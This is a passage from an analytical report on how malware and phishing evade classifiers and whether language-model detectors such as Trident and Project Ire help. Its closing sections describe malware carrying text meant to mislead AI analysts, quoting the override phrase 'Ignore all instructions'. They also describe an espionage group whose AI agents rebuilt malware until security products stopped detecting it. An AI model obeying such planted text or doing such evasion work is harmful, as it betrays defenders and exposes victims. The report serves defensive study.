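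However, that information did not necessarily reflect what the program did, and it was not enough for the classifiers to work reliably on packers they had not been trained on. The classifiers were also vulnerable to deliberately altered files. A crypting service that changes its packer can therefore make a classifier's training out of date even if the malware inside stays the same. Retraining will help once the operator has examples from the new packer, but private testing delays their appearance.

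The study also found that carelessly trained classifiers flagged many harmless packed programs as malware. The researchers warned that such errors might have led to wrong labels in the data used in earlier studies. Dynamic analysis avoids part of the problem because a packed program has to unpack its code before running it, but malware may behave differently if it detects a sandbox.

### Attacks without a malicious file

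An intruder with a stolen password can log in as an employee and use the administration tools already on the network, so no malicious file reaches the classifier. CrowdStrike (2025) reported in its *Global Threat Report* that 79% of its detections in 2024 involved no malware, up from 40% in 2019. The company sells products that look for suspicious behaviour and account misuse, so its customers and methods may raise the figure. The figure also excludes intrusions that CrowdStrike missed.

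Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigates break-ins and reported in *M-Trends 2025* how the intruders had first got in. In the 2024 cases where it could tell, they had exploited software flaws in 33%, used stolen passwords or other credentials in 16%, and sent phishing emails in 14%. A better email classifier might have directly stopped only the phishing cases, although earlier phishing or malware may have supplied some of the stolen passwords.

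Intruders can sometimes turn off security software before running malware. A 2024 advisory on the Akira ransomware group, by the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and European partners, describes attackers exploiting a flawed driver (a program with deep access to the operating system) to shut down antivirus processes. The classifier may be able to recognise the ransomware, but it is no longer running, so retraining it would not help. Vendors can instead protect their software against tampering and block drivers with known flaws.

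### Evasions that nobody records

All these sources are more likely to include failed evasions than successful ones. Boulila and colleagues could study a phishing email only if an employee had noticed and reported it. Suppose 1,000 clumsy messages and 1,000 convincing ones pass the filters, and employees report 30% of the clumsy ones but only 3% of the convincing ones. The researchers would receive 300 clumsy messages and 30 convincing ones, so about 91% of their sample would be clumsy, compared with half of the messages that passed the filters.

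Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Confirmed malicious messages at the five companies fell from about 885 a month in the last ten months of 2023 to about 518 a month in 2024. The filters may have improved, phishers may have sent fewer messages, or employees may have missed more of them.

Private testing also distorts the record because malware that fails the test may never leave its author's computer. Vendors therefore mostly see files that have passed, and they don't recognize the ones that still evade detection. Joyce and colleagues found some files that had initially evaded detection for their EMBER2024 dataset by rescanning old files, but only those that antivirus products had since begun to detect.

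Defenders who catch a file or page may still be unable to tell how its author chose the disguise. A blurred logo looks the same whether a phisher guessed or a program tried hundreds of alterations and kept the one that worked. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore call for forensic methods that could identify calculated attacks after the fact.

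## Language models as detectors, and attacks adapted to them

Small or brief campaigns may give operators too few labelled examples to retrain a classifier. A large language model might need fewer, because it has already learned from a wide range of text and code. In principle, it can infer what a sender wants from what an unfamiliar program did or what an unfamiliar message asks for. To find out whether this works better than retraining a narrow classifier, researchers would have to give both systems the same evidence and test them on later attacks.

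### How Trident uses a language model

Saul, Chia and colleagues came close to such a test in *Trident* (2026). For Windows programs in the BODMAS collection, they downloaded VirusTotal's reports of what each program did in a sandbox, such as which processes it started and which files it created. They removed all verdicts and static analysis from the reports. The resulting dataset covered 50,090 malicious and 40,803 harmless programs. They used programs that had appeared by September 2019 for training and those from the following twelve months for testing.

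The researchers first gave 1,000 of the reports to Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose language model from Google, and asked whether each program was malicious. The model caught 96.2% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of the harmless programs, far too many for a working detector. One harmless program had changed the computer's internet proxy settings, which the model labeled suspicious. When the researchers wrote a rule to flag such changes and ran it on 7,006 harmless programs, it matched 158.

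They therefore used the model mainly to write rules, which they could test before relying on them. The model read the report on each of 4,307 malicious training programs, picked out the behaviours that seemed to distinguish the program from harmless software, and wrote a short rule to find each behaviour in other reports. This produced 13,998 rules. The researchers discarded any rule that missed the program it came from, ran too slowly, often caused errors or matched any harmless training program. They sorted the remaining 8,648 into 2,396 groups, because many rules described the same behaviour.

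The rules classify a new program as harmless if no group of rules matches it, malicious if more than six groups match, and uncertain otherwise. Trident then takes a majority vote among this result, the verdict of an ordinary classifier that uses EMBER's static features, and the language model's own reading of the sandbox report. It consults the language model only when the rules and the static classifier disagree. If the rules are uncertain and the other two disagree, the static classifier's score decides, with a lower threshold if the language model suspects malware. This tie-break decided 1.2% of cases.

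### Results on later malware

The table shows average results over the test months. Only the classifier in the second-to-last row received any new labels after September 2019.

| Detector | Malware caught | Harmless files flagged | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees trained on sandbox reports | 91.3% | 2.51% | 0.945 |
| Neurlux, a neural network trained on sandbox reports | 92.5% | 0.97% | 0.957 |
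| Language model's rules alone | 94.2% | 1.60% | 0.964 |
| Rules, with the language model deciding uncertain cases | 93.6% | 0.24% | 0.966 |
| Static classifier, never retrained | 93.6% | 0.10% | 0.966 |
| Static classifier, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% | 0.978 |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% | 0.982 |

Over the year, the F-measure of the static classifier, which was never retrained, fell from 0.975 to 0.91, while Trident's began and ended at 0.975. Trident also did slightly better than the retrained classifier. It would catch about 60 more of every 10,000 malicious files and flag about five fewer of every 10,000 harmless ones.

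However, the retrained classifier received very little new information. Each month, Saul and colleagues added a random 1% of the previous month's labelled files, about 66 files. In Kan and colleagues' Android tests, labelling 1% of new apps gave less than half the benefit of labelling them all. Saul and colleagues' result therefore shows that Trident can match light retraining without new labels, which would save experts a lot of work, but not that it would beat a vendor's classifier retrained on thousands of new files.

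Saul and colleagues attribute the stability mainly to better detection of new malware families. In 11 of the 12 test months, the rules and language model together missed a smaller share of malware from new families than the static classifier did. But new families explain little of the gap that opened late in the year. The table gives the share of malware that each approach missed in September 2020, the last test month.

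| Malware family | Share of the month's malware | Missed by static classifier | Missed by rules and language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 84.9% | 15.3% | 3.4% |
| New | 15.1% | 27.0% | 16.8% |

Out of 1,000 malicious files from that month, the static classifier would miss about 116 more than the rules and language model. About 101 of those 116 would belong to families the classifier had already trained on. By then, the rules and language model were better mainly at recognising familiar malware whose files had changed but whose behaviour had not.

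Most of the malware that the rules missed had very short sandbox reports. Some programs had crashed, and others had probably detected the sandbox and done nothing harmful. A language model can't infer much about behaviour that the sandbox never recorded, so Trident still needs the static classifier for these files.

### Was it the reasoning?

Trident has three possible advantages over a retrained static classifier: it uses behavioural evidence, its language model contains far more knowledge about software and malware, and the model can reason about what a behaviour is for. The experiment separates the first advantage from the other two reasonably well. Neurlux was trained on the same sandbox reports, and for the first six months its F-measure was slightly higher than that of the language model's rules. It then lost accuracy while the rules held steady, so behavioural evidence alone did not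 prevent the decline.

The comparison still favours the language model in some ways. Neurlux is an older design that uses only selected parts of each report, while the language model read the whole report. Trident also gains from combining detectors that make different mistakes. Saul and colleagues did not test a vote between the static classifier and Neurlux, so it is unclear how much of Trident's final lead a combination of only conventional detectors could have achieved.

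Reasoning is harder to separate from knowledge. Saul and colleagues suggest that the language model avoided accidental patterns, and give an example from another study. In one collection of sandbox reports, the word "Spotify" occurred in 3% of samples, all of them malicious. A narrow classifier trained on that collection would learn to treat the word as a sign of malware, but a language model has learned that Spotify is a music service. This plausibly explains why the rules last longer, although the researchers did not test it directly. The explanation relies more on general knowledge than on reasoning about an attacker's aims.

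The model's training data extended to January 2025, more than four years after the last test month, so it may have included published analyses of test malware from families that were new in 2020. To check for this, the researchers collected malware that first appeared in 2026. They had a newer version of Gemini write rules from 4,307 of these files and tested the rules on another 589. The rules caught 93.9%, almost the same as the 94.2% in the main experiment.

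This is good evidence that the model can write useful rules for malware it has never encountered. It is weaker evidence of how long the rules last, because the files used to write and test them came from the same 2026 collection. The researchers also had no harmless programs from 2026, so they could not measure false positives on current software. To rule out the advantage of hindsight, they would have to write rules today and test them on malware that appears over the next year.

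The low false positive rate came largely from ordinary labelled data. When the model judged reports by its own reasoning, it raised far too many false alarms. Testing each rule it wrote against thousands of harmless programs removed many of the bad ones, and the remaining rules are narrow programs that do not reason. The language model did the work of an analyst who studies each piece of malware and writes signatures for its behaviour. This still differs considerably from the defences in earlier experiments, where people had to choose the features.

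None of the malware in these tests was written to evade Trident. Saul and colleagues argue, probably correctly, that attackers would find it harder to invent a new way of surviving a restart or hiding a file than to add dummy code to a program. But malware authors already try to detect sandboxes, and an author with access to Trident's verdicts could look for behaviour that the rules do not cover.

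### Microsoft's Project Ire

A sandbox report describes only what a program did during one run. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a prototype that also examines what the program's code could do. Specialised tools first identify the file type and map how the parts of the code connect. A language model then chooses further tools, such as decompilers (which turn machine code into more readable code), and summarises the important functions one at a time. It records the evidence for each conclusion, and another tool compares the claims in the final report with that evidence and with statements from human experts.

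Microsoft reported two tests in 2025:

| Test | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly available Windows drivers | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 files awaiting expert review | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

The harmless drivers came from Windows Update. The malicious ones came from a public database of drivers that attackers had used, so some of them may have been in the language model's training data. The other test is more informative, because the files were newer than the training data and none of Microsoft's automated systems had been able to classify them. Project Ire found only about a quarter of the malware, but the existing systems had failed to detect any of it.

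Those figures imply that slightly more than half of the 4,000 files were malicious, which is why most alarms were correct despite the 4% false positive rate. If only one file in 1,000 were malicious, the same error rates would produce about 150 false alarms for each real detection. Project Ire is useful for difficult files already considered suspicious but would be a poor replacement for the classifiers that scan everything.

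The results don't show that reasoning about intent caused the gain. Project Ire had decompiled code, memory analysis and documentation, and Microsoft did not report how a conventional classifier would perform with the same material. The better evidence may account for much of the gain. But collecting this evidence requires deciding which functions to examine next, which experts had done until then. Microsoft also reports that Project Ire was the first reverse engineer at the company, human or machine, to build a case strong enough to justify automatically blocking one particular piece of malware from an advanced hacking group.

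The system also misinterpreted the purpose of some code. In a program that shuts down antivirus software, it correctly identified the harmful function but misread another function as an attempt to obstruct analysis. The checking tool marked that claim as unsupported, and Microsoft later fixed the problem by updating the decompiler's rules. So even here, part of the improvement came from people giving the system better information.

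### Gmail's language model

Google has published much less evidence. Wen wrote in December 2024 that the language model Gmail had introduced that year blocked 20% more spam than before. Like the RETVec figure, this figure may describe a single component. If it means the model caught a fifth of the spam that used to get through, Gmail's overall detection rate would rise only from, say, 99.90% to 99.92%. Google did not publish the underlying rates or any change in false positives.

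Google trained this model on spam, phishing and malware, so its success would not show that general reasoning is enough. Wen also says that the model reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. If Gmail uses those reviews to train its other filters, much of the benefit could come from retraining them sooner and with more labels, with the language model doing work that people had done before. To isolate the effect of reasoning, Google would need to compare the language model with an ordinary classifier trained on the same reports and given the same information about each message.

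### Cost and the filters in front

None of these three accounts gives a price per item. In Trident, the sandbox is a large part of the expense, because running a program can take five minutes or more. Saul and colleagues cite Microsoft's figure of 4.5 million new malicious files blocked every day. Running each of them for five minutes would occupy about 15,600 sandboxes around the clock, not counting harmless files. Saul and colleagues therefore expect an operator to use other methods for the easy cases.

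With a cheap classifier in front, the average cost per file is

a + s(b + tc)

where a is the cost of the cheap classifier, s is the share of files it passes on, b is the cost of a sandbox run, t is the share of those files that also go to the language model, and c is the cost of the model's answer. Suppose, with invented prices, that the classifier costs 0.001 cents, the sandbox 0.5 cents and the language model 5 cents. If 2% of files go to the sandbox and a tenth of those go to the language model, the average is

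0.001 + 0.02 × (0.5 + 0.1 × 5) = 0.021 cents

Sending every file through all three stages would cost about 5.5 cents, more than 250 times as much. Gmail seems to save money in a similar way. Wen describes a separate AI model that runs only after the existing defences have flagged a message as risky, then evaluates hundreds of signals and chooses a response.

The files in Project Ire's harder test had reached the end of the process and were waiting for experts, so its cost should be compared with that of an expert's time, which is far more expensive than a classifier's verdict. A system much too slow and expensive to scan every file could still save money on these files.

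But this saving weakens security, because a disguised file that the lightweight classifier confidently accepts never reaches the stages that might have recognised it. Even if an operator ran every file in a sandbox, Trident would not send the language model malware that both the static classifier and the rules had labelled harmless. An attacker may therefore only have to evade the classifier and the rules. Operators can reduce this risk by sending a random sample of accepted files for closer examination, although a sample is unlikely to include a rare targeted attack.

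### Malware that calls a language model

Attackers can use the same models. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described five malicious programs that used language models or were designed to influence them.

| Program | Role of the language model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the program's own code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Writes scripts for ransomware as it runs | Experimental |
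| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands that collect files and system information | Used in attacks |
| QUIETVAULT | Searches the victim's computer for passwords and similar secrets | Used in attacks |
| FRUITSHELL | Target of text meant to mislead AI security tools | Used in attacks |

PROMPTFLUX is the most relevant to evasion. One version prompted Google's Gemini to rewrite the entire program every hour, so that signatures for older versions would no longer match. Its developer had left unfinished parts switched off, though, and Google judged that it could not yet compromise a computer. It also depended on an outside service, and Google disabled the accounts and other resources associated with the malware. PROMPTSTEAL, which Russian military hackers used against Ukraine, was the first malware Google's team had seen query a language model during a real operation, but it used the model to write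 commands, not to disguise itself.

By mid-2026, there were many more examples of AI-enabled malware but still few signs of widespread use. McBroom (2026), in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, analysed 405 samples for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Only 12 had appeared on computers protected by the company's endpoint product. About 97% were known only from sandboxes and VirusTotal, and most of the collection consisted of demonstrations, security tests and researchers' submissions. The company's products blocked every attempt to reach a customer with one of these samples.

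McBroom concludes that AI changes how malware is written but not how it runs, so existing behavioural detection still works. This fits the Trident results, in which familiar malware kept its behaviour while its files changed. However, Palo Alto Networks sells behavioural detection, and its count could include only malware it had recognised as AI-related. Malware written with a language model may look like any other malware once the attacker removes the obvious traces. The 12 endpoint cases are therefore weak evidence of how many attackers use AI when developing malware.

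Google's later reports suggest that this less visible use was growing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that attackers were developing malware more productively in the last quarter of 2025. By May 2026, the group was reporting that AI had sped up the development of polymorphic malware, whose code changes from copy to copy, and that attackers were adding AI-generated decoy code.

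### Rebuilding malware after each detection

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the clearest case of attackers using AI to evade detectors. A Russian-speaking espionage group used Anthropic's own models while targeting government, military and diplomatic organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected, and the group then used the new version in live operations. People intervened mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

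Crypting services and private scanners had long supported the same cycle, and Avery had automated part of it in an experiment. This case was new because an active espionage group no longer needed a person to study each detection and prepare the next version.

This shortens the time a new detection stays useful. If a vendor takes a day to release a signature and an attacker takes a week to respond, the signature protects customers for most of that week. If the attacker responds in an hour, the signature protects customers against new versions for only an hour. Anthropic argues that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around traditional detections faster than defenders can develop them.

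The qualification matters because Anthropic gives no figures for how long each rebuild took, how many succeeded or which products they evaded. The company could see what the group asked its models to do, so it is a good source on the method but a weaker one on the results. Its warning concerns defences that rely on static detection alone. A rebuilt program that still steals passwords and contacts a control server may be recognisable by its behaviour in a sandbox. However, some of the group's malware stopped victims' computers from receiving security updates, so a better signature or a retrained classifier would not have helped those computers.

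As in the laboratory attacks that used only verdicts, the agents needed to know only whether the detector had caught the latest version. The language model helped by making sensible changes to a working program, which random alterations often break.

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in November 2026, looks more broadly at attacks using software that lets AI agents search for and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September but no new kinds of weakness. The tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but they worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run.

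The agency added that the attacks were noisy and so easy to detect, though future tools might be stealthier, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This judgement covers intrusions in general, not just attempts to evade malware classifiers. It suggests that many attackers were using AI to attempt more break-ins, which does not require disguise. David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, had also warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences were not yet mature enough to rely on. In December, the agency followed up with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which warns that progress in the most advanced models changes the risks for all organisations.

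### Text aimed at AI analysts

Language models can follow instructions, which gives them a weakness that narrow classifiers lack. When a model analyses a suspicious file, it receives the analyst's question along with material from the file. Some malware authors now include text meant to influence the model's answer. A conventional classifier would treat this text as another feature, and the text has no effect on how the malware runs.

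*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) studied this practice for Talos, Cisco's security research group, using 84 malware samples from four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. In tests, the most effective techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Attackers can add the text with almost no effort, so even an unreliable trick may be worth trying. They also copy it from one another. Over 15 months, Talos found the wording from one early sample in nine other scripts by at least four actors.

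A 35% success rate against a language model does not mean that 35% of such malware would get past a complete product. In Trident, for example, the model reads a record of the program's behaviour instead of the file's text, and a wrong answer from the model is only one of three votes. The risk is greater where a model reads the file directly and its verdict alone decides whether anyone investigates further.

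Fetterman advises defenders to keep using AI tools but to design them to treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. Text meant to influence the model can also help defenders, since it has to be readable to work, and developers of legitimate software have little reason to include a message telling a security tool that the software is harmless. A simple filter can search for such messages before the language model processes the file, although attackers can reword them, as spammers did when filters learned their vocabulary.
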